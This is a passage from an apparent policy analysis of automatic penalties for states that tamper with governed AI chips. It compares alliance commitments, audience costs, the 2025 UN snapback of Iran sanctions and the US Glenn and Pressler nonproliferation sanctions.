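Reiter doubts that states tie their hands much over war. He argues that governments will sacrifice some credibility to stay free to keep out of the wrong war. In his account, every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible wording that lets a member stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. He finds no clear violations of those treaties, but such loose wording is hard to violate. He also finds that states have not tried to make their threats credible by letting computers start a war. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described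 as a doomsday machine, did not give a computer that power.

This record is discouraging for automatic penalties, but Reiter limits his claim to commitments to go to war, where a wrong decision can destroy the country. In other areas he expects governments to weigh credibility against flexibility case by case. Halting chip shipments does far less harm than a war, so governments might accept a stricter rule for it. But a government afraid of escalation expects harm beyond the lost shipments. Reiter also expects states that do commit themselves in advance to keep as much flexibility as they can. For chips, this probably means a waiver, much like the one in the American child-soldiers law.

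A loose rule may still be useful as a signal. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier writers had often confused. In the subtitle, Martin describes institutions as "weak commitments and costly signals". A government that agrees to an automatic penalty over the objections of its chip exporters shows that it cares about tampering, even if its lawyers could find a way out of the rule.

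### Whether voters would hold it to its word

A government's own public might hold it to a threat when the law cannot. Audience costs are the political damage that leaders suffer when they make a threat and then back down. Fearon introduced the term in 1994, according to Reiter, and argued that democracies face higher audience costs and can therefore make more credible threats. Schelling had made the related point in 1956 that democratic and totalitarian governments may differ in their ability to bind themselves through public opinion. If the theory is right, a president who had championed an automatic penalty would suffer politically for waiving it, so foreign governments would take the penalty more seriously.

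Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in the crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give several reasons. Leaders avoid unambiguous, committing threats because they consider them imprudent. Voters care more about the substance of a policy than about whether a leader's words and deeds match. And authoritarian governments do not understand democratic politics as the theory requires, which is a problem for a rule aimed largely at China.

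Defenders of the theory reply that historians are bound to find few cases. Washington Monthly's *Are Threats More Credible When They Come from Democracies* (2012) notes that the argument is hard to test because much of it concerns moves that leaders don't make. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* explains that the higher the audience costs a leader expects, the less likely that leader is to make an empty threat. The historical record is therefore a biased sample, missing the leaders who would have faced the highest audience costs. Researchers can get around this with survey experiments, in which some respondents read about a leader who backs down and others about one who does not. However, people may not vote the way they answer surveys.

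The reply shows that the thin record does not refute audience costs, but it does not supply the missing evidence. The disagreement may matter less for an automatic penalty than it seems, because both sides would expect few leaders to make clear threats that they might have to abandon. If they are right, few leaders will want to sign a strict penalty rule.

The public's view of the policy itself could matter more. Duck of Minerva observes that large majorities of Americans would prefer to avoid a conflict with a nuclear-armed North Korea, so a president who backed down would not look incompetent, and North Korea's leaders know this. American voters might also prefer to avoid a trade war over 400 broken seals.

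### Whether the violator believes it

The violator uses its own estimate of q to decide whether to tamper. Suppose that the penalty in the worked example is irrevocable, but the violator thinks that retaliation has an 80 per cent chance of getting it lifted. It expects to gain 1.2 from tampering, so it tampers. If inspectors catch it, the penalty takes effect, and the violator retaliates in the mistaken belief that this will help. It ends up 25 worse off than if it had left the chips alone, and the punisher loses 17. Under a discretionary rule, the punisher would have done nothing and lost neither the 5 nor the 20.

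A binding rule that the target does not believe in can therefore be worse than no rule, and Schelling put great weight on making commitments visible. He advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment in carrying out the threat. If the limits are vague, the target will realise that both sides will want to interpret them in a way that avoids the punishment. A threat should apply to acts that everyone can see, even if this makes it somewhat arbitrary. For example, it might have to cover carrying weapons instead of using them.

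The punishment also has to be visible. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to countries without them. The plan was not convincing, because the agency had not fixed the base figures and nobody would be able to tell afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A promise to "reduce" chip exports to a violator would have the same defect if the agreement did not specify the normal level.

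For governed AI chips, this advice favours a trigger based on events that anyone can count, such as missed location checks or broken seals, over one based on the host government's intentions. However, an innocent state can also set off a trigger based on countable events.

Schelling also recommended dividing a large threat into small ones. If a donor threatens to end all foreign aid, it may seem to be bluffing, because carrying out the threat would hurt both sides. It is easier to believe that the donor will withhold a little aid for each small misuse of funds, and the first few cuts show that the rest will follow.

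Small penalties can also discourage retaliation, as the worked example shows. If the tampering is divided into ten steps, each worth 1 to the violator and each carrying a penalty of 3, every step has an expected value of 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so none is worth taking. If the violator would still lose 5 by carrying out a reprisal, it has no reason to retaliate against a penalty of 3, even if the reprisal is certain to work. This advantage depends on the violator having only large reprisals available. If it can delay a few mineral shipments with as little harm to itself as the punisher suffers from delaying a few chips, smaller penalties do not make retaliation less worthwhile.

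Violators can also divide their actions into small steps. Schelling warned that an opponent may do this if the only penalty is a large one, since each step would be too small to trigger it. A rule that applied only once 400 seals were broken would give a state a reason to break 399.

### Retaliation for its own sake

The seller of the house has nothing to gain by refusing $16,000, but Schelling allowed that he might be enraged and refuse out of "sheer spite". States have better reasons than spite to hit back at a penalty they cannot undo. They may want to discourage other governments from adopting similar rules, and they may fear looking weak at home if they accept a foreign punishment without a response. Schelling also argued that carrying out a threat, even at a loss to oneself, can be worthwhile because it makes later threats more credible. This reasoning applies to a violator as well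 as a punisher. A violator can even announce beforehand that it will answer any chip penalty with an export ban, so that both sides are committed in advance.

Suppose that, in the worked example, retaliation is worth s to the violator for its own sake, whether or not the penalty is lifted. If s is more than 5, the violator retaliates even against an irrevocable penalty. With s at 8, it gains a net 3 each time it retaliates, and the expected value of tampering rises from −14 to −11.6. Tampering is still a bad idea for the violator unless s exceeds 22.5.

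The rule therefore deters almost as well as before, but the punisher is much worse off. When s is above 5, an irrevocable penalty no longer prevents the reprisal, and the punisher loses 17 from each detected violation. A government that accepted an automatic penalty on the promise that nobody would retaliate would face unexpected retaliation the first time somebody broke the rule.

It is hard to say how often states retaliate only to change a decision. China's restrictions on rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 could have been an attempt to change Japan's position on the islands, a warning to others, a gesture to the Chinese public, or all of these. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, the two cases he used to illustrate his approach, because he saw them through microeconomics and a parochial American view of the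 Cold War. It also criticises a wider American habit of substituting technical fixes and military force for political insight. An automatic penalty would be open to the same criticism if the governments that designed it had only guessed what the other side would retaliate for.

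## The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, 2015 to 2026

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way for UN sanctions to return without a vote to impose them. Iran warned the other governments negotiating the deal that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side, and the text of the deal records this warning. Britain, France and Germany used the mechanism in 2025, which provides some evidence of what happens when states set off an automatic penalty against another state.

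The parties to the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, were Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspections in return for relief from sanctions, including those the UN Security Council had imposed in a series of resolutions from 2006. The UN Security Council (2015) annexed the deal to Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. The old resolutions lapsed once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had confirmed that Iran had taken its first steps under the deal.

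### From a complaint to the return of sanctions

Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a party that suspected a breach first referred it to the Joint Commission, where the parties met. The Commission had 15 days to resolve the complaint, and the foreign ministers then had another 15. Either side could also ask a three-member Advisory Board for a nonbinding opinion, alongside the ministers' review or in place of it. Each side chose one member, and the third was independent. The board also had 15 days, after which the Commission had up to five days to consider the opinion. If the complainant was still dissatisfied, it could stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or do both. The process took at most 35 days unless the parties agreed to extend a deadline.

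Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution, reproduced in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), governed the next stage. Within 30 days of the notification, the Council had to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submitted a draft in the first ten days, the Council's president had to submit one, so members could not avoid the question by leaving it off the agenda. If the draft failed, six earlier resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. A determined complainant could therefore go from a first complaint to sanctions in about 65 days.

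The complaining state only had to believe that Iran had broken the deal, and nobody had to establish that it had. The Council said it intended to consider the Advisory Board's opinion and the views of the states involved, but neither could stop the countdown to the return of sanctions.

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Iran's critics would have needed Russia and China to let a resolution restoring sanctions pass. Resolution 2231 reversed this by requiring nine votes and no veto to keep the sanctions off. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". The EU uses a similar rule for some penalties against its own members. The Council also approved certain nuclear-related sales to Iran by default. When the Joint Commission recommended approving a sale, the approval took effect unless the Council rejected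 it within five working days.

Under paragraph 13, the sanctions would stay lifted if the notifying state told the Council before the 30 days ran out that the issue had been resolved. After that, only the Council could lift them, and any permanent member could veto the attempt. Iran therefore had most to gain from pressing the notifying state during the 30 days, when that one government could stop the sanctions from returning.

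The Council tried to protect firms that had traded with Iran in good faith. It decided not to penalise anyone for earlier business that the rules had allowed, and affirmed that the returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed. But the protection for contracts covered only work consistent with the deal, Resolution 2231 and the previous resolutions. Read literally, this last condition leaves little protection for a contract that the old sanctions would have forbidden. With a broader exemption, though, Iran could have used the 30 days to sign as many contracts as possible.

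Paragraph 8 set the arrangement to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, which fell 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal. On that date the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, and snapback would no longer be possible. Under paragraph 9, the arrangement would not expire if the old sanctions had already returned. Whether any UN sanctions remained after that date would therefore depend on whether a valid complaint had been made in time.

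### Six years of breaches

The United States left the deal in 2018 and began a campaign of "maximum pressure" against Iran. About a year later, Iran started to reduce its compliance, citing the American withdrawal. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), France's representative told a Council meeting on 9 June 2026 that Iran had persistently broken its commitments after 2019, despite European and American proposals in 2021 and 2022. He said it had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, potentially enough for about ten nuclear devices.

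The threat of snapback did not prevent these breaches, probably in part because Iran had already lost much of what the deal gave it. The deal had lifted American sanctions on oil sales, banking, shipping and the car industry, among other things, but from 2018 Iran could no longer avoid those sanctions by complying. The UN sanctions still in reserve mostly covered arms, missiles, nuclear technology and the assets of listed people and firms. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about how well snapback would have deterred Iran if the United States had stayed in the deal.

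The Europeans started the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, after months of threatening to do so (Hickey 2020, *A quick guide to the JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*). Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the first 15-day period was extended on 23 January and became open-ended on 4 February. The procedure was meant to take 35 days, but it could stay at its first step for years because each step had a deadline but no limit on extensions. Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never met about the complaint and that the later steps never took place.

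The United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020. The text of the resolution gave its argument some support, because paragraph 10 names the United States as a "JCPOA participant". Most Council members rejected the attempt, arguing that a state that had left the deal was no longer a participant. UN sanctions stayed lifted, although on the US reading they should have returned within about a month. The supposedly automatic step worked only if other governments and UN officials accepted that the complaint came from a state entitled to make it.

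It is less clear why the three European governments waited another five years. They may have feared that Iran would stop performing its remaining commitments, as it had promised to do in response to snapback. France's representative gave a different reason, that they were still seeking a negotiated solution and held seven discussions with Iran up to the summer of 2025. Snapback's design also encouraged delay. It could be used only once, so the governments had reason to keep it as a bargaining threat until shortly before it expired.

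### The 30 days in 2025

In June 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities and scientists, and the United States struck the enrichment site at Fordow. Inspectors lost track of the highly enriched uranium. During the twelve-day war, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present voting in favour, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. If the Europeans had held back for fear of Iran's promised response, they now had less reason to, because Iran had already stopped doing much of what it was threatening to stop.

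Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August, 51 days before the expiry date. At a Council meeting on 10 March 2026, the American representative said that the three countries had offered to extend the mechanism if Iran accounted for its highly enriched uranium, met its existing obligations to the IAEA and resumed direct diplomacy with the United States (UN Transcripts, *Non-proliferation*, 2026). He said Iran rejected all three conditions.

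Iran's foreign minister gave the Council a different account of the month. He said that Iran had signed a cooperation agreement with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, and that this addressed the Europeans' concerns about inspections. He also claimed that he had reached an agreement with his French counterpart two days before the Council met on 26 September, but that it failed because of American pressure. Both accounts describe the bargaining one would expect when the complainant can still call off the penalty.

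South Korea, as the Council's president that month, submitted the draft that paragraph 11 required. On 19 September four members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. On 26 September the Council rejected, by the same vote, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend Resolution 2231 and allow more time for diplomacy.

Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so nobody had to use the reverse veto. The reversed rule still mattered, because those nine opponents of relief would have been just enough to pass a resolution to impose the sanctions, but Russia and China would presumably have vetoed it.

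In the Western view, the sanctions returned at midnight GMT between 27 and 28 September. It was still the evening of 27 September in New York, which probably explains why British officials give the date as 28 September and French officials as 27 September.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognise

Russia, China and Iran hold that the European notification was void and did not restore the UN sanctions. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and the sanctions have ended permanently.

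Their main argument is procedural. Paragraph 37 of the deal requires a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute procedure, and the Europeans had taken only the first step, more than five years earlier. Russia denies that they took even that step. In the Europeans' favor, paragraph 11 of the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there is significant non-performance. But the deal is annexed to the resolution, and Sedehi argues that the two should be read together. He also points out that when Iran began to cut back its commitments after the American withdrawal, the Europeans rejected its justification because it had not exhausted the same procedure.

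The three objectors also accuse the Europeans of bad faith and invoke the "clean hands" doctrine, under which a party that breaks an agreement cannot exercise its rights under it. They say the Europeans failed to deliver the promised economic benefits and kept some of their own sanctions past October 2023, when the deal required them to lift those sanctions. Sedehi notes that the International Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to dismiss cases on clean-hands grounds at the preliminary stage, though it has left open whether the doctrine might matter at a later stage. He thinks reciprocity and good faith would be a better basis for the complaint.

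The Europeans seem to have the better case on the wording of paragraph 11 alone, but the procedural objection is serious. Neither the deal nor the resolution appoints anyone to decide whether a notification is valid. In practice, the UN Secretariat decided by treating this one as valid. It told member states that the sanctions resolutions applied again, and it restored the sanctions list and the website of the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions and is named after the resolution that created it. Russia called this a breach of the Secretariat's duty of independence under Article 100 of the UN Charter.

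In the Secretariat's view, the committee exists, but it can do little. It includes every Council member and decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no member objects within ten days. Sedehi explains that even its agenda needs consensus, so Russia or China can stop it from adding a name to the sanctions list or taking up a suspected violation. They have blocked its quarterly reports, although the American representative described one as a purely factual account of its activities. In June 2026, France said that they had also stopped the committee from appointing the eight candidates the Secretariat had selected for its panel of experts, which was to investigate violations. The National (2026) reported that the committee still had neither a chair nor a panel in September 2026.

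The panel then lost its mandate. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a one-year extension that eleven Council members supported, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia and China had also opposed a Council meeting about the committee on 9 June, but they lost that vote eleven to two because members cannot veto a procedural decision.

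| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Draft fails, so the sanctions return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 to allow more time? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Draft fails, so nothing delays the return |
| 9 June 2026 | Hold a meeting about the committee? | 11 | 2 | 2 | The meeting takes place |
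| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Two vetoes end the panel |

The sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and Russia and China could not stop this with nine members against relief. The monitoring panel would end unless the Council voted to keep it, so the two countries could end it even though eleven members supported it. Both results depended on what would happen without a Council decision, rather than on the number of supporters.

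Some governments do apply the restored sanctions. France said in March 2026 that states from several regions had asked the committee for exemptions, and the United States said the committee had approved some. Presumably neither Russia nor China objected to those. Otherwise, it is mostly hard to tell how widely governments comply, because the people who would have monitored compliance were never appointed.

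The United States accuses Russia of ignoring the sanctions outright. In a speech in October, the US ambassador claimed that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025, and that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and parts of Africa (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). These accusations come from an adversary, and no UN panel is available to check them. The United States now wants a monitoring body outside the Security Council. France has suggested copying the team that governments set up to monitor North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel doing that work in 2024.

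Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office accepts in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* (2026) that the Iran panel will no longer operate, but insists that the sanctions bind every member state. This may well be right legally, but it leaves each government to decide how seriously to take the obligation.

### Inspections, treaty withdrawal and war

The sanctions have not yet produced what the Europeans asked for. In July 2026 the IAEA said it could no longer fully monitor Iran's nuclear programme, and by then its inspectors had been kept out of the most sensitive sites for about a year. On 9 September the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that this was the first such referral in 20 years. In November Iran's foreign minister still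 described keeping the enriched uranium in the country as a red line (quoted in Mediafax's *Ministrul de Externe al Iranului spune că vrea să pună capăt războiului*).

Iran has talked about going further and leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but has not done so. Members of its parliament have registered at least ten bills to withdraw. In November the chairman of the parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass one quickly once the leadership decided. The foreign ministry's spokesman answered that no such decision had been made and that Iran was meeting its treaty obligations while it remained a member, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*. Western governments dispute that Iran is meeting those obligations.

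The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, five months after the sanctions returned. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June, but the memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. At the start of December, talks were still deadlocked and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, as The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) describes.

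Russia has come nearest to saying that snapback brought the war closer. Its representative told the Council in June that Moscow had warned in August 2025 that the Europeans were leading everyone into a dead end and that continuing to press the sanctions would feed a spiral of tension. China also said that forcing the sanctions through made a political settlement harder, but the root cause its representative named was the American withdrawal from the deal and two uses of force against Iran during negotiations.

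Britain argues the reverse, that Iran's nuclear escalation led to snapback and that the crisis of 2026 shows how dangerous Iran's nuclear and missile programmes were. The American representative described the sanctions as a peaceful means of resolving threats and accused Russia and China of obstructing "the possibility of peace". But the United States had gone to war with Iran three months earlier. If it saw the sanctions as an alternative to force, it evidently did not think they were enough.

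All of these speakers were defending their own governments' conduct. Snapback cannot have caused the first Israeli and American strikes or Iran's law on inspections, because they came before the notification. The war of February 2026 came afterwards, and snapback may have hastened it, delayed it or made no difference. The speeches do not show which, because they contain no evidence of how the American and Israeli governments reached their decision, or of whether Iran turned down an offer after September 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted.

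### Where the automatic part ended

Snapback did remove one decision from politics. Once the Europeans had notified the Council, they needed no further votes to restore the old resolutions formally, and two permanent members who strongly objected could not stop them. Ordinarily, restoring the resolutions over those objections would have been close to impossible. A rule that treats inaction as consent to a penalty can therefore work as designed, even against powerful opposition.

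The decision to complain was still political, because nothing in the text required the three governments to complain by a certain date or once Iran had a certain quantity of enriched uranium. They made the decision together, years after the breaches began and after at least one serious attempt to avoid it. Notifying the Council jointly may have eased the fear of being the only target of retaliation, but it also required all three to agree.

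The expiry date probably explains the timing better than anything Iran did that summer. To take effect before 18 October, a complaint had to reach the Council by about 17 September. Until then, the Europeans could always wait a little longer. The deadline overcame their hesitation, which was an advantage, but it also made them act within weeks of a war, while inspectors were shut out and talks were still going on. It also gave Iran a reason to stall, because the Europeans would have lost the threat for good if they had waited about three more weeks.

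The sanctions still depended on every government to carry them out, including those that objected. Because the complaint that triggered the sanctions was disputed, an objecting state could argue that they had no legal force and that it broke no rules by ignoring them. Sedehi expects that other states may use the same argument to hold back. A state that wants to weaken an automatic penalty may therefore find it easier to dispute whether it was validly triggered than to oppose the penalty itself.

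### What carries over to AI chips

An agreement on AI chips would face the same difficulty over triggers. If a complaint is valid only after consultations, someone must be able to decide when they are over, because a state accused of tampering would have every reason to prolong them. The agreement should also define carefully who may complain. In 2020 states disputed whether a country that had left the Iran deal could still use its penalty, and a chip supplier that had broken its own promises would meet the objection that Russia and China later raised against the Europeans. The inspectors' mandate would also have to continue by default. Otherwise, states that had failed to prevent a penalty could vote down the monitoring of it.

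The Iranian case was easier in one important way, because the sanctions already existed. The Council had passed the six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, with lists of names and a committee to oversee them, and every permanent member had let them pass. Resolution 2231 only had to provide for their return. The parties to a chip agreement would have to agree on the penalty itself before the first violation, when any of them might be the one penalized. If the agreement relaxed existing export controls, restoring those controls could serve as the penalty, but they would be the policy of one country or a few allies, not measures that the target's friends had once accepted.

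Iran was also not a great power. It had no veto in the Security Council, and snapback could impose UN sanctions only on Iran, whose own remedy was to stop carrying out its side of the deal. The United States and China would each want a penalty that applied to the other, and each would have to give up its veto over a penalty on itself. With ordinary trade restrictions, each could also do far more damage to the economies of countries that punished it than Iran could do to Europe's. So the European complaint of 2025 is little evidence that governments would complain about tampering by China, even under the same voting rule.

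A halt in chip shipments would be easier to enforce than the sanctions on Iran. Almost any country can sell weapons to Iran or buy its oil, whereas only a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If those firms' governments supported the halt, a Russian refusal to recognise it would matter much less. This advantage would apply mainly against a state that has to import its chips. A halt in shipments to the United States would require Taiwanese and Dutch firms, and the American companies that design most of the chips, to defy the US government.

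In paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Security Council decided that the Iran deal's provisions should not set a precedent for any other state or for principles of international law. Negotiators can still copy the voting rule, but a state that dislikes the idea can quote that paragraph against it.

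## Mandatory penalties in US law, the EU deficit rules and the League of Nations

UN sanctions on Iran returned only because three governments complained, but a mandatory penalty needs only an official finding. This might remove politics from the decision to punish, or it might only move the politics to the finding, to the officials who carry out the penalty, or to the legislature that can change the law. Since the 1970s, the US Congress has used such laws to try to force presidents to punish the spread of nuclear weapons. The EU has tried similar penalties for budget deficits, and the League of Nations tried them for war.

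### Seven sanctions and no waiver

Three American nonproliferation provisions are named after senators. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off economic and military aid to countries that acquired uranium enrichment technology without international safeguards. The Pressler amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan, and barred aid and military sales unless the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. The Glenn amendment of 1977 punishes, among other things, a nuclear test by any country that had not tested before 1967. It is now codified in the U.S. Code section on nuclear transfers and detonations.

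At first the president could waive the Glenn sanctions in the national interest. Congress took that power away in 1981, when the Reagan administration wanted to resume aid to Pakistan. Senator John Glenn of Ohio complained that the United States "did nothing, absolutely nothing" after India used American materials in its 1974 nuclear explosion. The Senate voted 51 to 45 to make the sanctions mandatory if India or Pakistan conducted a nuclear test, and then extended the rule to any country receiving American aid. This history comes from *Giving Nonproliferation Norms Teeth* (Rydell, 1999). Rydell worked for a Senate committee and helped Glenn draft the 1994 law that strengthened the amendment.

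By the 1990s the United States gave much less foreign aid, and Glenn argued that a threat to withhold it no longer had much effect. The 1994 law therefore listed seven sanctions. The United States must end most aid, arms sales and military financing. It must refuse government credit, oppose loans from bodies such as the World Bank, forbid American banks to lend to the offending government, and block exports of certain goods and technology.

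The president can delay the sanctions once per test, for up to 30 days, by certifying that imposing them immediately would harm national security. Only days when Congress is in session count, so a delay could last well beyond a calendar month. The certification also opens a fast route through the Senate for the joint resolution he needs before he can waive the sanctions. The administration of George H. W. Bush asked for a waiver over transfers of bomb parts and designs, and the final law includes one, but it has no such waiver for a test. Grimmett (2001), in *Nuclear Sanctions*, a legal analysis for Congress, points out that the section also provides no way to end the sanctions, so Congress would apparently have to pass another law to end them.

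### The tests of May 1998

India announced three nuclear tests on 11 May 1998 and two more on 13 May, and President Clinton signed the finding against India that same day. Pakistan announced five tests on 28 May, and he signed an identical finding on 30 May. According to Grimmett, nobody had invoked the section before. Clinton did not use the 30-day delay in either case, although he had criticised automatic sanctions weeks earlier.

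The law worked as Glenn had intended, at least at this step. But the finding was unusually easy to make because both governments had announced what they had done. A state that tampers with AI chips is unlikely to announce it.

Carrying out the sanctions took longer and left officials many choices. Congress had not defined "humanitarian" aid, or said whether a "country" included its state-owned companies. The US Export-Import Bank stopped new business in India on the day of the finding, but the administration did not announce its overall plan until 18 June, and the Commerce Department did not write its export rules into regulations until 19 November. The administration had to "oppose" international loans to both countries, but in July it said it would abstain when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) voted on a loan to Pakistan, and considered this sufficient. Rydell adds that it had already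 endorsed a $543 million World Bank loan to India, which the *New York Times* described as chiefly humanitarian.

The sanctions also led the G8, a group of large economies that included the United States, to agree to postpone loans to both countries, except those for basic human needs. This held up $1.17 billion in loans to India.

India and Pakistan faced the same list of sanctions for their nuclear tests, but the Congressional Research Service judged the effect "disproportionately punitive toward Pakistan" because the two countries had different ties with the United States. The sanctions hurt Pakistan more even though it had tested in response to India. A halt in AI chip shipments would also affect states unevenly, since some could make their own chips.

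### How wheat growers got the sanctions loosened

Congress began to undo the sanctions within two months, mainly to help American farmers. The rule against government credit had no exemption for food, and Pakistan was a large buyer of American wheat. Clinton signed the Agriculture Export Relief Act on 14 July, in time for American growers to take part in a Pakistani tender for 365,000 tonnes of wheat that was due to close the next day.

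| Date | Measure | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Agriculture Export Relief Act | Exempted farm credits until September 1999, and medicine and fertiliser permanently |
| 21 October 1998 | India-Pakistan Relief Act | Let the president waive most economic sanctions for a year; he did so for many of them on 1 December |
| 25 October 1999 | Defence spending law for 2000 | Let him waive all the sanctions with no time limit, though the military and technology ones only on national security grounds |
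| 27 October 1999 | Clinton's waiver | Lifted many non-military sanctions on India but only farm credits and bank lending for Pakistan, where the army had just seized power |
| 22 September 2001 | George W. Bush's waiver | Lifted everything that remained for both countries |

The last waiver came eleven days after the attacks of 11 September, when the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had been hinting for months that it wanted to drop the sanctions on India. The Commerce Department's list of restricted Indian and Pakistani organisations shrank from hundreds after the tests to 24.

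The cost to American exporters was enough to get the economic sanctions loosened, and neither country had to retaliate. Making a penalty automatic does not reduce its direct cost, which Congress was unwilling to bear in 1998. Chipmakers would lose far more from a halt in shipments than American wheat growers lost in Pakistan, and would presumably lobby at least as hard.

The administration also wanted more discretion over sanctions in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Seeks Flexibility in Imposing Sanctions* describes a Senate hearing in September 1998 at which Stuart Eizenstat, a senior State Department official, called flexibility "an absolute necessity". Several senators thought his plan would give the president too much power, but Glenn agreed that his own amendment was obsolete.

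### Pakistan before 1990

A president who wants to avoid a mandatory penalty can avoid making the finding that triggers it, and successive presidents did this with Pakistan for most of the 1980s. The United States had cut off aid in April 1979 under the Symington amendment, after finding what it considered incontrovertible evidence that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. Later that year the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. Congress then repeatedly authorised waivers for Pakistan. Rydell counts five waivers that presidents used between 1982 and 1990, and more than $5 billion in military and economic aid. Pakistan made its greatest progress towards a bomb in the same years.

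The Pressler amendment was supposed to make this harder. Under the definitions used for chips, it was a default penalty, because aid would stop unless the president signed a certificate. But Reagan and then Bush signed it every year until 1989. The wording helped them, since the test was only whether Pakistan "possessed" a device, and Pakistani officials insisted that having the parts of a bomb was not the same as having a bomb. State Department lawyers rejected the simplest version of this argument in 1987, concluding that a country might possess a device it had not assembled.

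In October 1990 Bush did not sign, and the aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan the year before, so Washington needed Pakistan less. The rule did have some effect, because without it a president could have let the aid continue without signing a statement about Pakistan's bomb. But for five years, whether the penalty took effect depended on a president who had strong reasons to sign.

The cut-off also meant that the United States could no longer deliver F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for. In December 1998, the United States agreed to compensate Pakistan with $324.6 million in cash and another $140 million in goods and benefits. A chip agreement would raise the same question of compensation if a halt blocked delivery of processors that the buyer had already paid for.

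### Chinese missiles and ring magnets

American law also required sanctions for transfers of missile technology, with heavier ones for complete missiles and their main parts. From late 1992 there were reports that China had shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed the lighter sanctions, for related technology, and it lifted them in late 1994 in return for Chinese promises. It maintained that the evidence of complete missiles was too weak. American intelligence agencies stated publicly in 1999 that Pakistan had the missiles. The administration did not make a finding in the heavier category until November 2000, when it also waived the sanctions on China in return for a new promise.

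The delay lasted about eight years. Some of the doubt may have been genuine, because no one had witnessed China delivering the missiles. But officials also knew that the finding would oblige them to disrupt trade with China, and they had no deadline for deciding.

In a smaller case, China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium in 1995, and the administration decided that sanctions were not warranted (Kan 1996, *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*). One penalty in the 1994 law, a ban on Export-Import Bank finance, applied only to a country that had "willfully" helped another to get a nuclear weapon. In May 1996 the State Department's spokesman said that senior Chinese policymakers had assured Washington they were unaware of the sale. This successful defence was much the same as that of the maintenance contractor in the case of the 400 broken seals.

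### Clinton on "fudging"

Clinton described this pressure in April 1998, at a White House meeting with about 60 evangelical leaders. He was asking them to stop supporting a bill that would punish religious persecution abroad with trade and aid sanctions. He said automatic sanctions put enormous pressure on the executive branch "to fudge an evaluation of the facts". According to the Deseret News, he had not expected reporters and learned only later that someone had invited one.

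He did not say that his own administration had fudged anything, and his remark should be read with some caution because he was also arguing for more power for himself. But it fits the handling of Pakistan and the M-11s. When officials bend a finding to avoid a sanction, the penalty is missed and they also damage the evidence that other governments rely on. Under a discretionary rule, officials could at least have said openly that China had shipped the missiles and that they had decided not to punish it.

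Two months later, Congress tried to prevent such evasion by lowering the standard of evidence. The Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act required penalties lasting at least two years for any foreign firm if there was "credible information" that it had helped Iran's missile programme. The House passed it 392 to 22 and the Senate 90 to 4.

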